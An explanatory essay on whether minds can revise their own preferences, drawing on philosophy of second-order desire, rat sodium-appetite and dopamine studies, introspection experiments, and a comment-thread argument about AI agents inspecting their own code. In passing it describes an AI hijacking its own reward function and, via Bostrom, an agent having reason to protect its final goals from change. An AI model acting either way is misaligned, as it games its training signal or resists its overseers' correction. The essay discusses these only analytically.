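# How far a mind can revise its own preferences: hard-wired motives, the limits of introspection, and agents that can read their own code

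## What is being claimed about minds and their preferences?

A preference is a disposition to favour one outcome over another. People also have opinions about their own preferences. A smoker, for example, may wish that he didn't enjoy cigarettes. Philosophers have long asked how far a mind can act on such a wish, and psychologists and neuroscientists have since contributed evidence. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) came to the question because a program, unlike a person, could in principle read and rewrite its own code, so they had to ask what such a program would do with its goals.

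Genes produce some human motives, and people are aware of only part of what motivates them. Someone might conclude from this that people can do little to change what they want, or, with a larger leap, that the same is true of every possible mind. Whether either conclusion follows depends a good deal on how its terms are defined.

### The basic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in common speech "preference" can mean a comparative evaluation, a favouring of one thing, or a ranking of choices. The definition above covers all of these, since a disposition to favour something may show in choice, in feeling or in considered judgement. These three can conflict. Nora, for example, wishes she did not crave sweets. She feels drawn to the cake and eats it, while judging that she would be better off without it. Going by her feelings and her choice, she prefers cake, but going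 by her considered judgement, she does not.

A desire is simpler, because it involves no comparison. Wanting tea is a desire; wanting tea more than coffee is a preference.

A final goal (often called a "terminal goal") is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. A commuter wants the train to run on time so that she can get home, and she wants to get home to have supper with her children. She may want that supper for no further reason. An onlooker cannot always tell final goals from instrumental ones. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture.

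A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, or to each whole history of the world, and theorists use it to model what an agent pursues. Suppose someone ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 300, 20 and 1. The sizes of the numbers matter when she has to choose between a certain coffee and a coin toss for tea or water. With the first set, the toss averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as the coffee, so she is indifferent. With the second, it averages (300 + 1)/2 = 150.5, against 20 for the coffee, so she takes the toss. She can have these preferences without a table of numbers in her head, though a programmer can write such a table into a machine.

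A reward signal, by contrast, is a working part of the agent. It marks an outcome as good or bad and drives learning about what to pursue. Someone who enjoys a pastry from a new bakery may walk that way the following week without quite deciding to. The value the bakery now has for her is a learned value. An agent can get the reward without achieving the goal, and *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) distinguishes the two in the case of AI, where an agent might hijack its own reward function. A child who gets one sweet for each drawer she tidies is in much the same position once she finds out where her parents keep the jar.

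Introspection is finding out about one's own mental states from the inside, by a route that no outside observer has. People learn that they have a headache this way, but they learn that they snore from another person or a recording. Knowledge of the second sort is third-person self-knowledge. It includes whatever a person learns about herself from behaviour, measurement or theory, and whatever a program can learn about itself from its own code.

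Self-modification means that an agent acts to change its own program, weights, brain or goals. (Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts.) A driver who drinks coffee before a night journey does this in a modest way, by deliberately altering her brain for a few hours.

### Preferences about preferences

Much of the vocabulary of the modern discussion comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Frankfurt called a desire to do or not to do something a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a particular first-order desire. He thought that many animals have first-order desires but that only human beings form second-order ones.

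Frankfurt identifies a person's will with her effective desires, the ones that move her to act. *Free Will XII*, Holton's lecture notes on Frankfurt, imagines someone who wants to go to Mexico and also wants to go to France. If she goes to France, her desire for France was the effective one. It follows that a person can want to have a desire without wanting it to be effective. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand them better, but has no wish to take the drug. A person who does want a particular desire to be effective has a second-order volition, which Sider's *Frankfurt’s Compatibilism* describes as "a wanting that something be your will". Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton. An unwilling addict takes the drug but wants the craving not to move him, whereas a wanton addict takes it without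 caring which of his desires moves him.

On Frankfurt's account, a person can want to do something without being aware that she wants to, so a hidden motive still counts as an ordinary desire. The teaching page *Frankfurt's Theory* sets out his list of conditions under which it can still be true that someone wants to do something, and this lack of awareness is one of them.

Three years later Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher and decision theorist, put the idea into the language of preference in "Preference among Preferences". His device was to let preference relate sentences. Let S stand for "I smoke" and A for "I abstain", and read ">" as "ranks above". A smoker's first-order preference is S > A. Since "S > A" is itself a sentence, it can take its place in another ranking, and the smoker who wishes he were otherwise has

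(A > S) > (S > A).

In Jeffrey's model, the unwilling addict prefers tobacco to abstinence but would rather prefer abstinence. One objection is that, on some plausible assumptions, even a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she has, so the addict's trouble needs some other description.

The economist Amartya Sen reached a similar structure by criticizing his own discipline. In "Rational Fools" (1977), he wrote that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to describe her interests, her welfare, her idea of what she should do and her actual choices. He asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006), and answered that someone with no use for distinctions among them "must be a bit of a fool". He proposed a ranking of preference rankings, which *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) connects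 with his interest in people who act on a commitment against their own advantage.

If X is a set of available actions and Y is the set of all possible rankings of those actions, a meta-ranking is an ordering of the members of Y. Sen gives an example with four rankings of the same actions: by personal welfare (A), by personal welfare excluding any sympathy for others (B), by what the person actually chooses (C), and by what morality most approves (M). One moral outlook might place these rankings in the order M, C, A, B. A meta-ranking may be incomplete, and it need not be a moral one. It can also express which tastes a person would prefer to have, as when she wishes she liked vegetarian food more.

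Sen concluded that watching what people choose reveals at most ranking C, and that learning the other rankings takes introspection and conversation. If introspection is unreliable, people's reports of the preferences they would like to have are as doubtful as their reports of the ones they have.

Such wishes are common. *Preference over preferences* mentions people who would like to prefer exercise to indulgent eating, and parents who wish their child preferred homework to television. The psychology project *second order preferences*, which covers conflicts between the two levels, adds Goethe's young Werther, who wishes he did not love Charlotte. It is less clear how these wishes should affect decisions. *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) argues that they do not override first-order preferences and have no bearing on actions aimed at ordinary ends, but count only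 where an action would change or maintain a first-order preference. If that is right, Nora's wish not to crave sweets is relevant when somebody offers her a way to stop craving them, but not when she is deciding whether to eat a particular slice of cake.

### A claim from a comment thread

The *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, April 2012) is an exchange between Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University. Wang argued that any intelligent system must be adaptive, so the goals it actively pursues will keep changing with its experience. In his view, designers can implant any goals they like at the start, but those goals may not stay dominant. Muehlhauser agreed about instrumental goals but not final ones. Quoting the philosopher Nick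 Bostrom, he replied that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, which gives it a reason to protect them.

In the comments, one reader proposed that changing one's goals is, from one's current point of view, as bad an idea as suicide. Another accepted this for humans but doubted it for machines. This commenter argued that an agent able to examine its own implementation in minute detail could compare various utility functions and pick the one that served it best, and the rest of the argument depends on this claim. The commenter said humans cannot do this because they introspect far less well, could not change their utility functions even if they wanted to, and have "never change your utility function" as one of their terminal goals. A non-human agent might have that goal but need not.

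The commenter imagined the agent copying itself and stepping through the copy's execution line by line, as a programmer does with a debugger. This would expose the agent's terminal goals, which it could then modify.

A commenter in the thread suggested judging goals by outside standards, such as efficient use of matter and energy or resilience to natural disasters. Another replied that an agent judges any new goal by its current one, so it would have no reason to care how its goals scored on those standards unless its current goals already gave it one. This is a fourth obstacle to a mind revising its preferences. Besides failing to see a motive, being unable to reach it, or not wanting to change it, a mind may have no standpoint outside its present preferences from which to choose new ones.

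### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, with the missing steps filled in, the commenter's case looks like this:

1. Some human motivation is hard-wired: genes build its source, and nobody learns it.
2. People cannot change what is hard-wired in them.
3. People introspect poorly, so many of their motives are out of their sight.
4. People cannot change a motive that they cannot see.
5. One of people's final goals is to keep the final goals they have.
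6. So people cannot rewrite their own preferences.
7. An agent that can examine its own implementation can see all of its motives, can change them, and need not have the goal of keeping them.
8. So such an agent could survey possible preferences and choose among them.

The thread gives no reason for saying that people could not change their goals even if they wanted to. Premises 1 and 2 supply the most likely reason, and premise 4 links poor introspection to being unable to change one's goals.

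The inference from "hard-wired" to "unchangeable" confuses a trait's origin with what can happen to it afterwards. Surgeons can replace the lens of the eye even though genes build it, while a native accent is wholly learned and may resist years of effort to change it. The argument also moves from some human motives in Premise 1 to preferences in general in line 6, so even a strict limit on revising the hard-wired motives would leave open whether other preferences can be revised.

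Concluding that a motive can't be changed because introspection can't detect it assumes that introspection is the only way to learn about or change a motive. Nobody can feel their own blood pressure, but a cuff can measure it and eating less salt can lower it. Similarly, people might learn about a motive from the evidence an outside observer would use, and change it through treatment, even if they still can't detect it by introspection. A motive might even change without anyone having identified it.

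Premise 5 is the oddest of the set, and its author was inconsistent about it, writing at one point that humans "definitely" have such goals and at another that he or she "probably" did. The unwilling addict and the reluctant smoker look like counterexamples. A defender can answer that the smoker wants to lose a craving as a means to health, a final goal he does not want to give up. But this answer works only if the premise is limited to final goals, in which case it is no argument against getting rid of cravings.

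Premise 7 combines an agent's ability to read its own code, its permission to change that code, and its wish to do so. An agent that can read its code may lack permission to change it, or may have permission and no wish to use it. The debugger passage treats the ability to read the code as though the other two came with it.

A limit on how far humans can revise their preferences doesn't by itself show that every mind has the same limit, or that better engineering could remove it. That depends on where the limit comes from. People can't multiply two ten-digit numbers at a glance, but a pocket calculator can. Neither people nor calculators can name the largest whole number, because there isn't one. Similarly, a limit that follows from having preferences at all would also apply to a machine, while one that comes from the human brain might not.

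### Four depths of revision

"Changing what one wants" can mean changes of very different depth, and a limit at one depth need not apply at another. Nora's trouble with sweets can illustrate four such changes.

The shallowest kind of revision is a change in behaviour. Nora stops keeping biscuits in the house and walks home along a street with no bakery. She eats fewer sweets but craves them as much as before. In Frankfurt's terms this is some progress, since the craving no longer makes up her will, but she wished not to have the craving at all.

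Learned values lie below behaviour. Nora is drawn partly by things she has come to associate with sugar, such as a particular shop or the end of the working day. Suppose the shop changes hands, she buys several stale pastries there, and after a while its window no longer tempts her. What she wants has really changed. But if she then tried an excellent cake from somewhere else, the sweetness would still register as good, and the learning would start over.

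To stop that, Nora would have to change the source of reward, so that sweetness no longer registered as good. She would then not learn to seek out new cakes. "Hard-wired" describes this level, which genes built in a person and which designers set in an AI by fixing what counts as reward. If premise 2 is true of anything, it is true here, and it could be true here even if learned values were quite open to change.

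The deepest change a mind can make is to its standard of revision, the preferences or principles by which it judges a proposed change to itself. Nora thinks her craving is bad because she wants to stay healthy. If she stopped caring about her health, her conflict would end just as it would if she lost the craving. Isaiah Berlin, in a passage that Sen cites, found this kind of success suspicious, because a man who can do little of what he wishes could make himself "free" by extinguishing the wishes. Ending a conflict this way seems harmless when the desire is for sweets, as *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?* remarks about chocolate chip cookies. It no longer seems harmless when the desire is envy, or when a racist resolves his conflict by ceasing to mind his racism.

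Nora would refuse the remedy because, judged by health, it clearly leaves her worse off. She might accept it for another reason, perhaps because she values a quiet mind more than a long life. In that case, a quiet mind was her standard all along, or had become it, and she has not yet considered revising that standard.

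## Which parts of human motivation are hard-wired?

Premise 1 of the commenter's argument is that genes build the source of some human motivation. Hardly anyone would dispute this for hunger or pain, since newborns dislike both without being taught. But a theory of hard-wired motivation also has to explain how people come to want things that no newborn wants, such as a promotion or a slice of cake from a particular bakery.

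### The steering and learning subsystems

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has proposed one such theory. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, it divides the brain into two interacting systems. The learning subsystem includes the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), the hippocampus, the cerebellum and the striatum (a deeper structure that helps to select actions). It produces little of use at birth and improves with experience, like a neural network whose weights start out random. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Genes specify most of its wiring, and it supplies the reward signals that train the learning subsystem.

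Nora's taste for cake shows how the two would work together. When she first bites into a slice, signals from her tongue travel by two routes, one to her cortex and one to her brainstem. The cortex is building a model of what cake is like. In the brainstem, innate circuits respond to the sugar, more strongly if she is hungry. These circuits make her mouth water and send out a reward signal.

Her brain then has to learn to predict that reward. Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains hundreds or thousands of circuits that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular response of the steering subsystem, such as goosebumps or tears, from current activity in the cortex. One of them predicts how rewarding a thought will be. If the cake is better than predicted, a correction signal adjusts that circuit's connections so that it predicts a higher reward next time.

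After Nora has eaten a few slices, the thought of the bakery alone produces a prediction of sweetness, and the steering subsystem responds to the prediction somewhat as it would to the taste. Thoughts that get a favourable response tend to stay in mind and guide action, while the others fade. So Nora tends to go home past the bakery instead of going straight home.

The Thought Assessors are meant to solve a problem for any theory in which genes control motivation. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist she admires may feel ashamed, but her genes can't contain a rule about scientists. She learned that concept during her life, and her genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent it, so they can't connect those neurons to a reward circuit. They can build a circuit that responds to something simpler, and a Thought Assessor can learn which concepts go with that response.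 For example, Byrnes thinks that innate circuits produce laughter when there are mild signs of danger but no real threat, as when a parent tickles a baby. Adults also laugh at jokes, or out of nerves, because they have learned much more abstract versions of the same situation.

If this is right, genes can't directly specify a desire for anything that a person must first learn to recognize. They can only make such a desire more or less likely, through the rewards that shape it.

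### What the anatomy supports

The main anatomical evidence comes from counts of cell types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, draws on recent atlases of the whole mouse brain. The atlases classify neurons by their active genes and list thousands of types. Most neurons are in the cortex and cerebellum, but these regions largely repeat the same few types. The greatest variety is in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem.

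Chen and Macosko attribute the difference to each region's job. A general-purpose learner can grow by adding copies of the same parts, while a system of innate drives and reflexes needs special parts for each job. Even swallowing requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order without letting food into the airway. They compare the steering subsystem to the reward function of the chess program AlphaZero, which gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss and leaves all the strategy to learning. An animal has many more ways to fail than a chess player, so its reward function needs many more entries. These entries need not be crude. Chen and Macosko count compassion and curiosity among the innate drives, along with thirst and itch.

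Some of these drives have known locations. Experimenters can make rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous by stimulating particular groups of cells in the steering subsystem. Asterisk also describes a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and drives the mouse to seek company. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, and each kind sends signals to a different compartment of the fly's learning centre. This arrangement is roughly what one would expect if brains contain many separate predictors, each with its own training signal.

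This evidence fits Byrnes's theory but confirms little of it. Many of the cell types in the brainstem may serve reflexes such as swallowing rather than reward, and a count of cell types in mice can't show which human motives are innate. The preprint also isn't an independent test, because it uses the theory's division into steering and learning subsystems to explain the counts. Asterisk, which is sympathetic to the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details".

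### The sodium-appetite experiments

A better test would be a case where an innate motive and past learning lead to opposite behavior, and salt provides one. Laboratory rats get plenty of sodium in their food, so a rat that becomes sodium-deficient for the first time has had no chance to learn how valuable salt is in that state.

Psychologists have used this fact since the 1960s. In the early experiments, rats short of sodium pressed harder on a lever that had once been paired with salt, or drank more of an almond- or banana-flavored solution that had once contained it. It was unclear whether these cues had become attractive in themselves or only signaled a possible way to relieve distress. It was also unclear whether the effect could overcome a strong learned dislike.

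In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) therefore began by teaching 12 rats to avoid a lever. Whenever the lever slid out of the wall, accompanied by a sound, a tube delivered a 9% salt solution into the rat's mouth. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and rats will rarely drink it by choice. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by a squirt of sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. Training included at least 50 pairings. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

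One night the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that produce the bodily signals of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The rats had only ever found the strong salt disgusting, but they approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them keener on levers in general.

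Robinson and Berridge let the rats taste the salt again only after this test. Signs of pleasure, such as licking movements, were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day, and signs of disgust fell by more than half. Given a milder salt solution overnight, the rats drank about 21 millilitres, compared with less than 3 in their normal state.

Several days later, with their sodium back to normal, the rats partly returned to avoiding the lever. Learning could have played some part in this, because by then they had tasted the strong salt as pleasant and had spent days with milder salt freely available. That makes this result harder to interpret than the rats' first approach to the lever, which such learning can't explain.

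In training, the rats had learned that this lever meant salt and that salt was nasty. In Byrnes's terms, the steering subsystem received a prediction that salt was coming and responded favourably because the body lacked sodium, overriding the learned prediction that the experience would be bad. The rats did not have to learn that salt is good for an animal short of sodium.

Brain recordings also support this. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the dopamine neurons of a rat's midbrain normally fall below their resting activity when the rat tastes salt. After sodium depletion, their response to salt peaks even higher than their response to sugar. These are responses to the taste, not to a cue, but they suggest that one of the brain's main reward signals can change sign with the state of the body. In a separate group of rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos,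 a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. The salt lever and sodium depletion together raised Fos by 1,700% in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region of the striatum that receives dopamine. Depletion alone raised it less and in fewer places.

The instant change doesn't extend to every kind of decision. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which rats had to rely on their memory of what an action had brought them. Those rats did not pursue the action that had produced salt until they had tasted salt again while depleted. An innate adjustment can evidently make an object attractive when it appears without changing the animal's plans.

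### A formula for the pull of a cue

Incentive salience is the name that Berridge and his collaborators give to the pull of a cue or a reward, the quality that makes an animal notice it and approach it. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, proposed a way to calculate it from two inputs, what the animal has learned and the present state of its body:

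Ṽ(sₜ) = r̃(rₜ, κ) + γV(sₜ₊₁).

Here Ṽ(sₜ) is the pull of the cue when the animal encounters it, and rₜ is the reward value the animal has learned to associate with it. V(sₜ₊₁) is the learned value of what comes afterwards, and γ, a number below 1, discounts that value because it is further off. The new element, κ (kappa), is a positive number representing the state of the body. If the body is in the same state as during learning, κ equals 1 and the pull of the cue is just its learned value. Appetite raises κ above 1, and satiety lowers it below 1.

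The function r̃ is either multiplicative or additive. The multiplicative form, r̃ = κ × rₜ, suits ordinary cases, such as hunger making a food cue more attractive. The additive form, r̃ = rₜ + log κ, can turn a negative value positive.

Suppose the rats have learned a value of −1.3 for the salt lever and sodium depletion raises κ to 5, the numbers Zhang and colleagues use in a simulation. Suppose also that nothing else of value follows the salt, so the last term is zero. Multiplying the learned value by κ gives 5 × (−1.3) = −6.5, so the rats should find the lever five times as repulsive, which is the opposite of what happened. Adding the natural logarithm of κ instead gives −1.3 + 1.61 = +0.31, which makes the lever mildly attractive. With a weaker appetite, at κ = 2, the sum is −1.3 + 0.69 = −0.61, and the rats would still avoid the lever, though less strongly. The sign changes when κ passes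 about 3.7. The learned value stays at −1.3 throughout, so when the body has enough sodium again and κ returns to 1, the adjusted value returns to −1.3.

A negative multiplier could also reverse the sign, but it would reverse the ranking of similar things too. If three salt solutions are worth −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 makes the nastiest one the best. Adding 4 gives 3, 2 and 1, so all three become attractive and the mildest is still the favourite, which Zhang and colleagues consider more realistic.

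The formula describes the salt results better than it predicts them. Zhang and colleagues chose their values of κ for illustration, and they select the additive form for cases where they already know the sign changes. They also acknowledge that the multiplicative form might be enough if a neuron's firing rate directly measures the pull of a cue, because a firing rate can't be negative.

In a later model, the body's needs determine whether salt's reward is positive or negative. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) defines the reward of a drink as the amount by which it brings the body closer to its ideal sodium level. In a simplified version, the ideal level is 10 and the present level is 4, a shortfall of 6. A drink that adds 2 units cuts the shortfall to 4, so its reward is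 6 − 4 = 2. For an animal already at 10, the same drink creates an excess of 2, so its reward is 0 − 2 = −2. The model applies the same rule in both cases, and only the animal's starting sodium level differs.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

Berridge and his collaborators distinguish "wanting", the pull just described, from "liking", the pleasure of getting a reward. They use quotation marks because both words have narrower meanings than usual, with "wanting" excluding a considered judgement that something would be worth having. Researchers gauge "liking" in rats by how they react to tastes. A rat sticks out its tongue and licks its paws for sugar, and gapes at something bitter or too salty. These reactions are indirect evidence of what the rat feels, but they are separate from how hard it works to get the reward.

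"Wanting" and "liking" usually rise and fall together. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives everyday examples of need making things more pleasant, such as warmth to someone who is cold. Frederick Toates, a psychologist, suggested in the 1980s that need also makes the cues for such things more motivating. The salt experiment can't separate "wanting" from "liking", since sodium depletion increased both. Over 80% of the rats made "liking" movements at the lever itself before any salt arrived.

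Changes in dopamine separate "wanting" from "liking". Researchers long regarded dopamine as the brain's pleasure chemical, until Berridge and Robinson (1998) argued in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* that it carries incentive salience, or "wanting", instead. (This is Terry Robinson, not the Mike Robinson of the salt study.) The later review *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* gathers supporting evidence. Rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet food, eat more of it and work harder for it, and blocking dopamine has the opposite effect. But neither change reliably alters signs of "liking" in animals or humans.

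In another experiment, which Zhang and colleagues use to support their model, rats learned that one cue led to a second cue and then to sugar. The first cue was the earliest sign of sugar, so a system that registers predictions should respond most to it. The second cue came just before the sugar and drew the rats most strongly to the dish. The sugar itself provided the pleasure. The experimenters then gave some rats repeated doses of amphetamine, which makes the dopamine system more reactive for a long time afterwards. A month later, they recorded from the ventral pallidum, a region through which these reward signals pass. The amphetamine had mainly strengthened the response to the second cue. The rats appeared to "want" the sugar more without predicting it better or enjoying it more, although this conclusion depends on the first cue, the second cue and the sugar separately isolating prediction,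 "wanting" and pleasure.

This could explain how an animal or person can keep wanting something after finding that it gives little pleasure. The formula has a term for what the animal has learned to associate with the cue and a term for the state of its body, but no term for how enjoyable it currently expects the reward to be. Zhang and colleagues make the point by distinguishing four kinds of utility: how good a person remembers something being, how good they predict it will be, how good it is when they experience it, and how strongly they are drawn to it. The last of these, decision utility, normally matches the others, but in a sensitized brain it can rise alone, producing what they call an irrational want. An addict may expect little pleasure from the drug, think it not worth taking and wish to abstain, yet still feel a powerful urge to take it when they meet a familiar cue.

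Frankfurt's unwilling addict could be in this condition. So could Nora, in a milder way, if someone convinced her that the bakery's cake was mediocre and she still slowed down at the window. Both know what they want and how much they will enjoy it, so more accurate beliefs about pleasure might do little to remove the want, at least directly. But the evidence for this comes largely from rats and from addiction, and other unwelcome desires may not work the same way.

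### How much do genes fix?

A single day's experience can reverse an adult rat's preference for salt, which ought to be hard to do if genes fix what counts as rewarding. In *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues (2014) gave rats nothing to drink for 24 hours except a 2% salt solution, which rats avoid when they have a choice. A week later, they offered the rats plain water and a 0.9% solution, which rats normally much prefer to water. These rats chose the water, and did so again 35 days after the original experience. They even avoided salt at 0.0125%, though they liked sugar as much as ever. Neither a day without any drink nor a day of salty food with water available had this effect.

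Greenwood and colleagues call this an "apparent destruction" of an ancient behaviour, but they favour ordinary learning as the explanation. An animal that feels ill after eating or drinking something unfamiliar often avoids the taste from then on, and the strong solution may have upset the rats' stomachs, although the experimenters did not check. They also found lasting changes in gene activity in the hypothalamus. These might suggest that the experience had altered the steering subsystem itself, but they can't be the whole cause of the aversion, because most of them also appeared in the dehydrated rats, which liked salt as before.

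Depleting the rats of sodium would have been a good way to decide between these readings. Robinson and Berridge's rats also had a strong learned aversion, and it gave way as soon as they ran short of sodium. Greenwood and colleagues gave their rats a less complete treatment, an injection of angiotensin II, one of the hormones that signal a lack of sodium. The rats drank more, but they still preferred water to salt more strongly than rats without the bad experience did. This is some evidence against the idea that the old appetite was intact beneath the aversion. It isn't decisive, because real sodium deficiency also involves a second hormone, aldosterone, and Robinson and Berridge's treatment mimicked both.

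There is another reason to doubt that genes settle the whole reward function in advance. In the model of Duriez and colleagues, an animal has an innate estimate of how much sodium a salty taste will bring, and experience corrects it. A rat short of sodium will drink lithium chloride as readily as table salt because the two taste alike to it, and it can tell them apart only after experiencing their effects on its body. Experience can therefore change the value of the taste even though the need for sodium is innate.

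Asterisk describes how a young songbird memorizes an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note is closer to or further from the remembered song. The reward therefore depends on the song the bird has learned, and a bird with a different tutor would find different notes rewarding. When the bird sings to a mate, its brain suppresses these error signals and it stops correcting its song. The bird presumably inherits the disposition to copy a tutor, but it has to learn the song itself.

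Even the steering subsystem changes over a lifetime. Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and social dominance all alter the strength of competing drives. They regard these shifts as programmed responses to particular triggers, unlike the cortex's open-ended learning. A teenager's new interests may be as hard-wired as a baby's hunger, even though they appear years later.

The dispute over how much is innate is therefore partly about how to define the reward function. If it includes the value of each taste, tune and person, then experience determines much of it. Genes may fix most of the rules the brain uses to assign those values, so the reward function could be mostly innate if it is defined as those rules alone. Nobody has yet worked out the rules behind human pride or friendship.

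Premise 2, that people can't change what is hard-wired in them, is most plausible for such rules. Even if it holds for them, it would limit people less than the commenter supposed. Robinson and Berridge's rats went from avoiding a lever to seeking it out, and partway back, within a week, though the rule about sodium could have stayed the same throughout. Most of what a person wants depends on learned connections between rewards and particular things, and further learning can change those connections without changing the source of reward.

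## How well do people know their own motives?

If most of what people want depends on learned links between rewards and particular things, knowing those links would help them. Premise 3 of the commenter's argument is that people mostly don't know them, because they introspect poorly. Psychologists have been testing this since the 1970s, and their results seem to conflict, largely because the experiments tested different kinds of self-knowledge.

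Suppose Nora buys a lemon tart instead of an éclair. She may know what she chose, how much each feature counted (for instance, the sharp taste a lot and the price only a little), and why a sharp taste matters to her at all. That reason could involve her grandmother's kitchen or how her brainstem responds to acid. She could easily be right about what she chose and how much the taste counted, but wrong about why it matters to her.

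### Plausible reasons

The best-known case against introspection concerns whether people know how much each feature of an option influenced their choice. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row was the best quality. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference.

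In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Learning such pairs raised the chance of a related answer, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. The students could still recall the pairs, but almost none mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Some may have been right, because, judging by these figures, about half of those who gave a related answer would have given it anyway.

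People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, yet 86% of those who read the description said it had added to the impact.

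Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions by working out a plausible reason for liking a pair of stockings, rather than by looking inward. The knit is a more plausible reason than the position on the table. If they are right, an outsider who shares people's ideas about what is plausible should do equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job. The file varied in details such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated her on four qualities and estimated how each detail had affected each rating. Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect their ratings.

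For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' estimates correlated at 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For likeability, sympathy and flexibility, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. The outsiders did just as well on intelligence, at 0.98, and about as badly on the rest. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of awareness, in which a correct report counts as evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. It's a good test, but this experiment applied it to group averages over only five details, so the results can't show whether any particular reader knew what had influenced her.

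The stocking study has the same weakness. The experimenters knew that position had influenced the group, but not which individuals it had influenced. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge other problems, including that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than their subjects at predicting what would have an effect.

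A philosophical objection is that the stocking study tested the wrong thing. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. A shopper might correctly report that she had compared the pairs, found the last one slightly smoother and settled on it, without knowing that its position had made it seem smoother. This rescues introspection in a sense, but someone who wants to change her preferences may need to know about the causes too.

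Embarrassment can't explain every result of this kind, because in some experiments people can't identify what influences them. *How the Brain Translates Money into Force* (Pessiglione and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which people briefly saw a picture of a pound coin or a penny, then squeezed a handgrip to earn a share of that amount. They squeezed harder for the pound even when they couldn't report which coin was at stake. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) flashed happy or angry faces too quickly for people to notice. Thirsty people then poured and drank more of a soft drink after the happy faces, though they reported no change in how they felt. This pattern resembles "wanting" without extra "liking".

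Newell and Shanks (2014), in a critical review called *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, argue that researchers have been too quick to conclude that people are unaware of what influences their decisions. A person may fail to mention an influence because the question comes too late or asks about something slightly different from what guided the choice. They may also have a hunch that they don't think is worth mentioning. On this view, many of the classic experiments show only that people didn't report an influence, not that they didn't know about it.

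### Choices that people never made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested whether people know what they have just chosen. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick with a hidden card to hand the person the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

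People noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13%. Counting everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed raises this to no more than 26%. People noticed somewhat more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but it made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. Johansson and his collaborators call the effect choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many people had cited but nobody had turned into a research programme. The method improves on the stocking study because the experimenters know, for each person's choice, when the explanation can't be the whole truth.

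Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found the explanations for the swapped ones just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some people cited a feature that only the face they were handed had, as if someone who had picked a blonde woman praised her dark hair. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn-looking woman. In these people, at least, the original choice had left some trace.

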